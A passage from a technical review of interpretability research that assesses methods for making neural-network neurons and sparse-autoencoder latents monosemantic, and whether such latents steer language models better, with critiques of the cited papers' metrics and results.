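To see whether SoLU neurons were easier to understand, members of the team looked at passages that strongly activated a neuron, without knowing which model it came from. They spent one or two minutes on each neuron and counted it as interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. In models with 1 to 40 layers, about 60% of SoLU neurons passed, compared with 35% of ordinary ones. In the largest model, with 64 layers and 50 billion parameters, the figures were 42% and 33%, a difference that could easily be chance with 60 neurons per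 model.

The LayerNorm also undoes part of what SoLU does. In the example, the four shrunken values have a mean of 0.19 and a standard deviation of 0.25, so the LayerNorm turns them back into exactly (1, −1, 1, −1). The rest of the network therefore receives the spread-out concept at full strength, but someone who reads the neurons before the LayerNorm, as the raters did, sees only weak activations that are easy to dismiss.

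Elhage and colleagues found signs of this in a neuron that seems to respond to "left" and "right", especially for parts of the body. One of them sorted about a thousand examples by whether they fit this description. Among weak activations, unrelated examples were much more common after the LayerNorm than before it. The check was informal, and the person sorting knew which examples were which. But performance also recovered when the LayerNorm was added, as it should if the model needs its hidden concepts.

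Elhage and colleagues still considered SoLU an improvement because it made more neurons understandable. They later added a note that they had become more pessimistic about their measure, because it relies on a neuron's strongest activations. A network trained to make those activations easy to interpret can move its other concepts into the weak ones. The rise from 35% to 60% therefore shows that SoLU makes neurons' main meanings easier to find, but not that it makes the neurons more monosemantic.

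### Suppressing monosemantic neurons

SoLU's designers assumed that monosemantic neurons were desirable and tried to limit the loss in performance. *Learning from Emergence* (Wang, Di and colleagues, 2023) proposed instead that large models perform well partly because they have fewer monosemantic neurons, so training should suppress them.

Their evidence includes an experiment with neurons for French in Pythia models of three sizes. Switching off such a neuron raised the loss on French text less in larger models. This could simply mean that larger models have several neurons for French, each pure, so in the terms used here, the experiment is about concentration.

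They measure a neuron's monosemanticity with the Monosemantic Scale, which is unrelated to the MS for images. It needs no labels and is quick to compute during training:

$$\phi(z) = \frac{(z - \bar z)^2}{S^2}$$

Here $z$ is the neuron's value on the current input, and $\bar z$ and $S^2$ are its mean and variance on earlier inputs. If a neuron has a mean of 1 and a variance of 4, a value of 7 gives 36/4 = 9.

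For a neuron that is either on or off, the formula reduces to $(1-p)/p$ when the neuron is on, where $p$ is the share of inputs that activate it. A neuron that fires on 1% of inputs scores 99 whether those inputs are all French text or an even mix of Korean text and HTTP requests. The scale therefore measures how rarely a neuron fires strongly, not whether it responds to a single feature.

In each batch, the method takes the neuron with the highest score and replaces its value with its mean, so the later layers can't use the original value. This alone would backfire, because training could push the neuron's original value higher. Suppose the neuron is at 7 for a picture of a cat and the later layers receive its mean, 1. If a higher value would reduce the loss, training pushes the neuron from 7 to 8. Wang and colleagues therefore reverse the sign of the gradient, which moves the neuron down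 to 6 instead. They call this reverse deactivation.

They tested it on BERT, with a set of language tasks called GLUE, and on three sizes of an image classifier called Swin. The middle column shows the version that backfires:

| | Unmodified | Mean value, normal gradient | Mean value, reversed gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, average GLUE score | 79.6 | 79.8 | 80.2 |
| Swin, small | 80.9% | 81.0% | 81.1% |
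| Swin, medium | 83.2% | 83.4% | 83.4% |
| Swin, large | 85.1% | 85.1% | 85.1% |
| Change in the scale after one update (large Swin) | −0.003% | +0.044% | −0.013% |

Wang and colleagues report that the improvements are statistically significant. Tuning the settings raised the GLUE average to 80.5. On a rainfall forecasting task, the untuned method reduced the two error measures by about 0.02% and 0.01%, and the tuned method reduced them by 0.5% and 3.8%.

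However, the middle column is a problem for their explanation, because that method raised the Monosemantic Scale yet did almost as well on images as the method that lowered it. Both methods hide a neuron's value from the later layers, which resembles dropout, a standard technique that switches off random neurons during training to prevent overfitting. That could explain the gains on images without reference to monosemanticity, though the reversed gradient seems to add some benefit on GLUE.

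### Encouraging decorrelated activations

In *Encourage or Inhibit Monosemanticity?*, Yan, Xiang and colleagues (2024) argue for the opposite policy. They point out that monosemanticity, as estimated from neurons' weights and biases, does not fall steadily as models get larger. By this estimate, GPT-2 models with 774 million and 1.5 billion parameters are more monosemantic than one with 355 million, while the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-Neo is less monosemantic than all three. They note that these models differ in training data and methods, so comparisons between them are unreliable.

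The estimate is doubtful. It multiplies the length of a neuron's input weight vector by its bias, and comes from a toy model in which this product is 0.33 when three concepts share two dimensions, 0 when four do and −1 when six do. A strongly negative bias therefore counts as a sign of superposition. But in the toy networks of Jermyn and colleagues, the monosemantic neurons were the ones with negative biases. The two findings are compatible because a neuron needs a negative bias to pick out one concept from an input crowded with many. In that case the estimate measures how crowded the input is, and a monosemantic neuron can still get a low value.

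Yan and colleagues prefer to study one model before and after training. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model to favour the better of two answers. DPO raised their estimate in the earlier layers of GPT-2 models. For Llama models, which have no biases, they used feature decorrelation (one minus the cosine similarity between the activations of different inputs), which DPO also raised.

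They then added a penalty to DPO that pushes decorrelation higher:

$$L_{\text{dec}} = \|zz^\top - I\|_F^2$$

The matrix $zz^\top$ contains the similarities between activations, $I$ is the identity matrix, and the double bars with the subscript $F$ denote the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The penalty is zero if all the activations are perpendicular and have length 1.

GPT-3.5 judged whether the models' answers met the criteria of three datasets, on toxicity, negative thoughts and sycophancy. The table averages the share of acceptable answers over the three:

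| | DPO | DPO with a sparsity penalty | DPO with the decorrelation penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 34% | 37% | 44% |
| Llama 2 7B chat | 56% | 53% | 64% |
| Llama 3 8B instruct | 49% | 51% | 53% |

These gains are larger than Wang and colleagues', but it isn't clear that monosemanticity caused them. Yan and colleagues attribute the penalty's benefit partly to a reduction in overfitting, which DPO is prone to when there is little data. A penalty on total activation, which should favour sparse neurons more directly, helped much less.

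Decorrelation also can't detect polysemantic neurons. Suppose 100 equally common concepts each have their own neuron, which is at 1 for its concept and 0 otherwise. The activations for different concepts are perpendicular, so decorrelation is 1, and an active neuron scores 99 on the Monosemantic Scale. If the activations are rotated so that every concept is spread over all 100 neurons, at +0.1 or −0.1 each, then every neuron responds to every concept. The Monosemantic Scale score falls to about 1, but decorrelation is still 1.

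Wang and colleagues could therefore be right that a lower Monosemantic Scale helps, and Yan and colleagues could be right that higher decorrelation helps, even in the same network. Their experiments also differ in task and in what they compare. Neither group tested whether training made individual neurons more or less pure with respect to labelled concepts, which was meant to be the point in dispute. Until someone measures this before and after both kinds of training, the results are better read as evidence about two ways to reduce overfitting.

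### Robustness to noisy labels

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Interpretability*, looked for benefits that ordinary accuracy might miss. They compared the features of an image network with two more monosemantic alternatives, an SAE trained on those features and a network trained with the same method but restricted to non-negative features. They then trained a linear classifier on each set, after replacing some of the training labels with wrong ones. These are the accuracies for 100 classes of ImageNet:

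| Wrong labels | Ordinary features | SAE latents | Non-negative features |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.8% | 66.2% | 66.7% |
| 50% | 56.4% | 59.7% | 62.3% |
| 90% | 34.4% | 45.9% | 48.1% |

(Learning is possible even with 90% wrong labels, because the errors are spread over 99 classes and the right label is still about eleven times as common as any wrong one.)

With correct labels, the monosemantic features barely reduced accuracy here, though the non-negative network lost 1.7 percentage points on a second dataset, CIFAR-100. The monosemantic features also did better when the test images contained noise. When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the whole network on 10% of the training images, keeping the features non-negative raised accuracy by 3.9 percentage points but lowered it on the training images, a sign of less overfitting.

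Zhang and colleagues attribute the robustness to monosemanticity, and support this with a toy model in which separated concepts are harder to confuse with noise. But both alternatives are also sparser than the ordinary features, and sparsity alone may make it harder for a classifier to memorise wrong labels. An SAE with a frozen random decoder would be a useful control here too, because if it were equally robust, monosemanticity would not be the reason.

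### Weight-sparse transformers

Most of these methods act on activations, but *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) restricts the connections. After each training step, the method keeps only the largest weights in every matrix and sets the rest to zero, until about one weight in a thousand is left in the sparsest models. A neuron with so few connections can't easily spread a concept over many others. The method also keeps only a quarter of the activations.

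They trained these transformers on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit, meaning the smallest set of units that can still do the task when all the others are frozen at their average values. Circuits in the sparse models had about a sixteenth as many connections as those in ordinary models with the same overall loss. Removing only the circuit's units badly damaged performance on the task, so the model depends on them.

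The complete circuit for quotation marks has 12 units and 9 connections. One neuron detects any opening quotation mark. A second is positive for double marks and negative for single ones, and a later attention step copies its value to the end of the string. This second neuron stores two concepts with opposite signs, as in the two-concept example from the first section, but the concepts don't interfere because an opening mark can't be both single and double.

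In a circuit for counting nested brackets, the model averages a bracket signal over the whole text, so the signal should fade in long lists. As predicted, the full model failed on long nested lists, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. This prediction could hardly have been made from a list of top activations.

A small circuit mainly shows that few units perform a task, not that each unit is monosemantic, since a unit with a clear role in one task may do something unrelated elsewhere. When Gao and colleagues checked units on the full training data, some were exactly monosemantic and others were not. In harder tasks, concepts were still spread over several units that also had other functions, though much less than in ordinary models. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines single weights and reports that a substantial fraction of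 the non-zero ones can be explained individually, unlike those of Pythia 70M, an ordinary model.

Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of the same ability, a far larger increase than any other method in this section requires. Making a model wider without adding non-zero weights improves its ability and interpretability, but Gao and colleagues have not scaled past tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping circuits readable. They do not expect weight-sparse models ever to match the most capable models.

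They suggest two ways around this. One is to combine sparse weights with a mixture of experts, in which each input uses only some parts of the network. They expect this to help both efficiency and interpretability. The other is to train a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary one, with learned maps that translate activations between them. The sparse model then only has to explain the ordinary one, and could be limited to a narrow set of important behaviours such as deception. In a first test, they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the ordinary model, which became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single mark.

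## Whether high-scoring features are better for steering

Many researchers want monosemantic features so they can control models as well as interpret them. If a latent represents only parrots, increasing its activation should make a model talk about parrots without otherwise changing its behavior. Pach and colleagues recommend using the MS to select latents for precise steering, and Härle and colleagues attribute their more reliable steering to the higher FMS of their guided latents.

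The FMS, MS and TMS all depend on when a latent is active, which the encoder determines, whereas steering depends mainly on the decoder direction. Replacing a latent's decoder direction with a random vector would leave all three scores unchanged, but the latent would no longer steer the model towards its concept. A high score can therefore predict good steering only if training tends to give high-scoring latents good decoder directions.

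### Clamping a latent and adding a direction

Clamping holds a latent at a chosen value $\alpha$, whatever the input. The SAE encodes the activation vector $x$, the researcher replaces the latent's activation $f_k$ with $\alpha$, and the decoder rebuilds the vector. Since the reconstruction is never perfect, the version in *Steering LLMs?* adds the original reconstruction error back at the end. The result simplifies to

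$$x' = x + (\alpha - f_k)\, d_k$$

The other operation skips the SAE and adds a fixed multiple of the decoder direction to every token's activation vector:

$$x' = x + \alpha\, d_k$$

Suppose a layer has two neurons and the current vector is (2.8, 0.9). A "dog" latent with direction (1, 0) has activation 2, and a "pencil" latent with direction (0.6, 0.8) has activation 1. The SAE reconstructs the vector as (2.6, 0.8), so the error is (0.2, 0.1). Clamping the pencil latent at 5 changes the reconstruction to (5, 4), and adding the error back gives (5.2, 4.1). Adding four times the pencil direction to the original vector gives the same result. But on a token where the pencil latent is already at 4, clamping adds only one times the pencil direction, while addition still adds four times.

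In both cases the component along the dog direction also rises, from 2.8 to 5.2, because the two directions overlap.

Published methods vary. Pach and colleagues clamp without restoring the error, so the model's output can change even if they leave every latent unchanged. Härle and colleagues rescale the decoder direction to the length of $x$ before adding it, so a strength of 0.4 adds a vector 40% as long as $x$. When they reduce several concepts at once, they also multiply each direction by its latent's current activation, which weakens the intervention where a concept is absent.

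### Effect and damage

Stronger steering affects the text more but also damages it more. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) shows this with a latent that promotes the word "hair". At a low strength, the model continues "She saw" as it would without steering. At a well-chosen strength, it writes about a girl in a crowd whose hair is a mess. At a high strength, it repeats "hair" until the text ends.

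A useful score has to take both into account. In *AxBench*, a language model rates each steered response 0, 1 or 2 for whether it includes the concept, whether it follows the instruction and whether it is fluent. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is zero if any of them is zero. The arithmetic mean would be more generous:

| Steering | Concept | Instruction | Fluency | Harmonic mean | Arithmetic mean |
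|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1.33 |
| Moderate | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.50 | 1.67 |
| Excessive | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.67 |

A model that ignores the concept gets two thirds of the maximum score under the arithmetic mean. *AxBench* uses half of its test instructions to choose the best steering strength for each concept and reports the score on the other half.

Other steering methods also cause this damage. *AxBench* cites several studies in which SAEs and other methods had to trade control against the model's general abilities, including Anthropic's 2024 study of social bias, *Evaluating feature steering*. Arad and colleagues cite the same study for another problem, that the texts that activate a latent do not reliably show how it affects the output.

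The amount of damage also depends on the model. When Härle and colleagues steered Llama 3 8B away from toxicity, toxicity fell by 91% and their grammar and spelling score fell by about 1%. In the 70-billion-parameter version, the same steering strength reduced toxicity by 86% and the grammar and spelling score by 12%.

### Steering with guided latents

Härle and colleagues compared their guided SAE with an ordinary one on four tasks: reducing toxicity, writing in Shakespearean style, doing both at once, and avoiding personal data. Their measure, the success rate, is the average of a concept score and a language model's rating of the text's quality. For toxicity, the concept score is one minus the toxicity estimated by Perspective API, a public classifier. For Shakespeare, it comes from a classifier trained on the same dataset, and for privacy, it is the percentage by which privacy violations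 fall. They also tested DiffVec, which uses a steering vector computed from labelled examples without an SAE.

| | Toxicity | Shakespeare | Both | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.89 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.41 |
| DiffVec | 0.97 | 0.66 | 0.82 | 0.42 |
| Ordinary SAE | 0.95 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.47 |
| Guided SAE | 0.98 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.53 |

Guided training nearly doubled the average FMS but raised the success rate by only 0.02 to 0.08. This comparison slightly understates the guided SAE's advantage, because the success rate is an arithmetic mean and the unsteered model already scores 0.89 on toxicity. The guided SAE improves on the unsteered model by 1.2 to 2.3 times as much as the ordinary SAE does.

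The privacy result is weaker than it looks. The unsteered model prevents no violations by definition, so its score of 0.41 must come from a quality rating of 0.82. If steering left quality unchanged, the guided SAE, which scored 0.53, prevented about 24% of violations, and the ordinary SAE prevented about 12%.

The improvements are also hard to attribute to monosemanticity. DiffVec has no latents, yet it beats the ordinary SAE by 0.02 on three of the four tasks and comes within 0.01 of the guided SAE on toxicity. Guided training changes the decoder directions as well as the FMS, and the better steering could come from those directions alone.

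Härle and colleagues suggest that the guided SAE does better because it adjusts the strength of steering to how strongly the concept is present, but their method does this only when it steers several concepts at once. When it steers toxicity or Shakespeare alone, the adjustment factor is fixed at 1. They also used the same steering strengths for both SAEs, and chose the strength for toxicity by testing the guided SAE, so the ordinary SAE might do better with a strength chosen for it.

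Across the three datasets with a published FMS, guidance raised the FMS by 0.11 for toxicity, 0.29 for Shakespeare and 0.34 for privacy. The success rate rose by 0.03, 0.08 and 0.06 respectively. The toxicity dataset had the smallest gain on both measures, but three datasets are too few to establish a relationship. The privacy data would allow a better test because it has 24 guided latents with different FMS values. Researchers could compare each latent's FMS with how much steering with it reduces its own type of violation.

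### Steering what a model sees

Pach and colleagues steered LLaVA by clamping latents in its image encoder, leaving the language model unchanged. They gave LLaVA a blank white image and asked for a love poem. As they raised a latent for pencils, the poem first gained pencil-like details and eventually became a poem about pencils.

In a larger test, Pach and colleagues asked LLaVA to describe an image in exactly one word. They clamped one latent at a time to 100 and used CLIP to compare the answer with the 16 images that most activate that latent. With a white image, the average similarity was 0.259 with steering and 0.212 without. For comparison, CLIP gives ImageNet images an average similarity of 0.283 to their own class names and 0.185 to random ones. Steering therefore moved the average from 28% to 76% of the way from the random-name score to the correct-name score. This is a much stronger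 result than the 22% improvement within this range that they report, which is just the relative increase from 0.212 to 0.259.

They also used 100 latents to compare clamping with difference-in-means steering, which adds the average activation on examples of a concept minus the average on other examples. GPT-4.1-mini judged the answers:

| | Clamped latent | Difference in means |
|---|---|---|
| *Inserting a concept* | | |
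| Concept appeared | 48.7% | 53.1% |
| Answer followed the prompt | 85.8% | 66.2% |
| Both | 42.4% | 35.8% |
| *Suppressing a concept* | | |
| Concept disappeared | 64.4% | 64.0% |
| Unrelated concept survived | 81.4% | 38.7% |
| Both | 52.5% | 33.3% |

For insertion, difference in means has a larger effect and does more damage, so using it at a lower strength might have brought the two methods closer. The suppression result is more convincing because both methods removed the target equally often, but clamping was twice as likely to leave unrelated content intact. This is some of the best evidence that SAE latents can have clean effects.

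None of these experiments tests whether latents with a high MS steer better than latents with a low MS. For the white image, Pach and colleagues used the first 1,000 latents. In a Matryoshka SAE of this size, those all belong to the first and most general group, so they may not be typical. The experiment measures the improvement in similarity for each latent, so correlating these improvements with the latents' MS would be an easy way to test the recommendation.

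Pach and colleagues acknowledge that high-scoring latents don't always steer precisely. Steering with a latent for golden retrievers could make LLaVA mention any kind of dog. They suggest that the language model may not distinguish breeds as finely as the image encoder does. If so, even a perfectly monosemantic latent with an ideal decoder direction would have a broad effect, because the language model has no narrower concept for it to trigger.

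### Deleting a concept

Filus and Pokuciński tested whether monosemanticity scores predict how well deleting latents removes a concept. For each SAE, they trained a linear probe to recognise image classes from the latents. They then deleted the latents with the largest probe weights for a class, measured the drop in accuracy on that class, and correlated these drops with each SAE's overall score. They report that the TMS predicts the effect of deletion better than the MS for anisotropic models such as CLIP, and about as well for other models.

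Their SAEs differ in $K$, however, which affects both variables in the correlation. Deleting five latents can remove half of the active ones when $K = 10$ but at most 8% when $K = 64$, so deletion should do more damage at low $K$ even if the latents are equally pure. The TMS formula also tends to give higher scores at low $K$. Comparing SAEs with the same $K$ and expansion factor would avoid this problem, but the experiment has only two of those for each model, one TopK and one BatchTopK.

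Deletion in this experiment also differs from steering because the vision model never runs on the altered activations. The probe reads the SAE's latents directly, so the experiment measures how much information about a class the remaining latents contain. This is closer to measuring how concentrated the information is than to measuring the latents' effect on the model.

### Comparison with prompting and supervised vectors

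*AxBench* reports the most influential negative result. It takes its concepts from written descriptions of Gemma Scope latents, with 500 concepts for each of four layers across two Gemma 2 models. For each concept, a language model writes 144 training examples for the supervised methods, and half of the examples contain the concept. Prompting steered best, followed by fine-tuning. SAEs were not competitive at steering or detection. Difference in means was among the best methods for detection.

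Arad and colleagues later repeated the SAE test for the 9-billion-parameter model and added a rule for selecting latents. Their results appear below next to the published *AxBench* scores, on the scale from 0 to 2. LoRA is an efficient form of fine-tuning that trains small additions to the model's weights. ReFT-r1, which *AxBench* introduced, learns a single direction for both detection and steering.

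| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Difference in means | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE, in *AxBench* | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, repeated without selection | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, repeated with selection | 0.546 | 0.470 |

A low score for an SAE in this benchmark does not necessarily mean that its latents steer badly, because the judge checks whether the response contains the concept in the latent's description. For example, steering with the Dart latent that has the wrong description on Neuronpedia could produce perfect Dart code and still get a concept rating of 0. Prompting doesn't have this problem because the prompt asks for the described concept directly. The benchmark therefore tests the latent and its description together. That is reasonable for someone who wants to look up a concept and steer with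 it, but it doesn't distinguish poor latents from poor descriptions.

### Latents that detect and latents that produce

Arad and colleagues explain the poor results by distinguishing latents that respond to a concept in the input from latents that put it into the output. They use the logit lens, which multiplies a latent's decoder direction by the model's output matrix, to find the 20 tokens the latent promotes most. They then compute two scores from these tokens.

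The input score uses texts that strongly activate the latent. It is the share of the most activating tokens that are also among the 20 promoted tokens. For the output score, they give the model the neutral prompt "In my experience," and raise the latent by a large amount. They then find the promoted token with the best rank $r$ and its probability $p$, and compute

$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right) p$$

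where $|V|$ is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. The output score is $P$ with steering minus $P$ without it. The rank hardly matters in practice. At most $1/p$ tokens can be at least as likely as a token with probability $p$, so a token with a probability of 0.1 is always in the top ten. The output score is therefore roughly the probability that strong steering gives to the latent's most successful token.

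The "hair" latent, from layer 22 of 26, has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. A latent from layer 8 that activates on "primary" has an input score of 0.82 and an output score close to 0. Strong steering with it makes the model write "school" repeatedly. The latent seems to signal to later layers that the current word is "primary", so the model predicts what usually comes next.

In a random sample of 100 latents from every layer of two Gemma 2 models, high input scores were most common in the first half of the layers and high output scores in the last third. The few latents that scored high on both tended to produce words that often accompany their concept. For example, a latent for "contact" made the model write about lenses.

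The findings show that the tokens that activate a latent are a poor guide to what it will make the model write. They don't show whether monosemantic latents steer better or worse than polysemantic ones, because the input score does not measure monosemanticity. A latent that is active only on "New" in "New York", and promotes "York", is monosemantic but has an input score of 0. A latent that responds to several unrelated words and promotes those same words could have an input score of 1, even though it is polysemantic.

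Selecting latents by output score improves steering. In the table above, Arad and colleagues kept only latents with an output score of at least 0.1. This improved the steering score by a factor of 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31, compared with their own repetition of *AxBench* without selection. They describe the improvement as nearly threefold because they compare their selected latents with the original *AxBench* results, which were much lower than those of their repetition. They attribute that difference to different instructions or an unstable judge.

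Filtering out latents with low output scores also removes their concepts from the SAE's average, while prompting and LoRA are still scored on all 500 concepts. A fair comparison would score every method on the remaining concepts. For someone who needs a particular concept, a low output score is a useful warning that the available latent won't work, but it doesn't provide a better one.

### Interpretability and steering in 90 autoencoders

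*Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* most directly examines whether high-scoring features are better for steering. It used 90 SAEs, each with about 16,000 latents, covering three language models, five SAE types and six levels of sparsity. Each SAE received an automated interpretability score and an average *AxBench* steering score for 100 latents. The study then compared the two rankings using Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of SAE pairs that both scores put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

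The correlation was 0.298, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.42. The more interpretable of two SAEs was therefore also better at steering about 65% of the time. The relationship was stronger among sparse SAEs:

| Average active latents | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| 50 | 0.54 |
| 80 | 0.35 |
| 160 | 0.18 |
| 320 | 0.18 |
| 520 | −0.22 |
| 820 | −0.05 |

Each row covers only 15 SAEs, and only the first is statistically significant by itself, but the overall decline looks fairly clear.

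Part of this correlation may come from errors in the automated descriptions rather than from the latents themselves. The steering test measures the output against a concept taken from those descriptions. A wrong description makes it harder to predict when a latent is active and also makes successful steering look like a failure, so it lowers both scores. The automated interpretability score also doesn't distinguish pure latents from polysemantic ones, so the figure of 0.298 is evidence about how well descriptions predict steering, and only indirectly about purity.

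The paper also proposes its own selection rule, called Δ Token Confidence. It looks at the $k$ most likely next tokens and computes

$$C_k = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \ln p_j$$

with and without amplifying a latent. It then selects the latents that change $C_k$ most in either direction. The paper treats a lower $C_k$ as higher confidence, but this is often wrong. If the top two probabilities change from 0.5 and 0.3 to 0.9 and 0.05, the model has become more confident, yet $C_2$ rises from 0.95 to 1.55. The mistake doesn't affect which latents the rule selects, because it uses only the size of the change.

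| Average steering score | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 3B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Δ Token Confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

The paper reports an average improvement of 52.5% over the output score. The averages in the table work out to improvements of 41%, 37% and 13%, so the 52.5% may be an average of the percentages for individual SAEs. Even these smaller improvements could be too high, because the method tries several groups of latents and keeps the one that steers best for each SAE. Surprisingly, a rule that ignores the latent's concept still works. Many latents seem to barely affect the next token, and avoiding those seems to be a large part of choosing well.

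The paper's most surprising claim is that interpretability stops mattering among the latents that steer best. Its evidence is a rank correlation of −0.07 between an SAE's interpretability and its steering gain, the percentage by which selection improves its steering score. But this gain doesn't measure how well the selected latents steer. Suppose selection raises one SAE's score from 0.10 to 0.25 and a more interpretable SAE's score from 0.20 to 0.40. The second SAE steers better both before and after selection, but its gain is 100% and the first SAE's is 150%. Interpretability could therefore have a clear positive correlation with the final score even though its correlation with the gain is near zero. The paper could report the correlation with the final score instead.

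### Selecting latents with labelled data

*Steering LLMs?* offers the strongest evidence so far that accurate detectors can also steer well. It selects latents by how well they match the tags that users gave to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites. A latent counts as present in a post if it is active on a large enough share of the tokens. The match with a tag is an F1 score calculated as if only one post in a thousand had the tag. If $R$ is the share of tagged posts in which the latent is present and $q$ is the share of other posts, the score is

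$$F = \frac{2R}{1 + R + 999q}$$

This strongly favours purity. A latent present in half of the baseball posts and 0.1% of the others scores 0.40. One present in 90% of the baseball posts and 1% of the others scores only 0.15, although it would be far more accurate on a balanced test like the one in the FMS. The method worked much less well when the assumed frequency was higher. The paper suggests that this is because users often leave out relevant tags, which makes good latents appear to have false positives. Another possible reason is that purer latents steer better.

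On the *AxBench* scale, the selected latents in Gemma 2 9B came close to the published score for LoRA on several of the websites but scored below prompting. They steered better than random latents even when both groups kept their original Neuronpedia descriptions, so better labels can't explain the whole improvement. Adding the output score to the selection criteria helped only modestly, and very sparse SAEs had no clear advantage over less sparse ones.

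The comparison with LoRA is not exact, because LoRA's score comes from *AxBench*'s own concepts, many of which are more complex than tags such as "baseball". Prompting did better with the tags than with those concepts, and LoRA probably would too.

These results seem to contradict Arad and colleagues, who found that latents that detect a concept rarely produce it. The results may differ because the latents detect different kinds of things. A latent active throughout a post about baseball represents the topic, so strengthening it is likely to keep the model writing about baseball. A latent active only on the word "primary" represents the word the model has just processed, so strengthening it makes "school" more likely than another "primary". If this is right, purity could help with steering towards topics and styles but be of little use for latents that identify individual words.

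A single latent may also be too narrow, however pure it is. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) tested the common practice of choosing the latents whose activations correlate best with the desired behaviour, and found that it does not pick the most effective set. Latents that closely resembled the direction of a linear probe for the behaviour were about as effective for steering as the top-ranked ones. The paper connects this with feature splitting, where several latents share a concept. Each of these latents can be pure and still carry only part of what steering requires, so using the whole group may work better than using only the highest-scoring latent.
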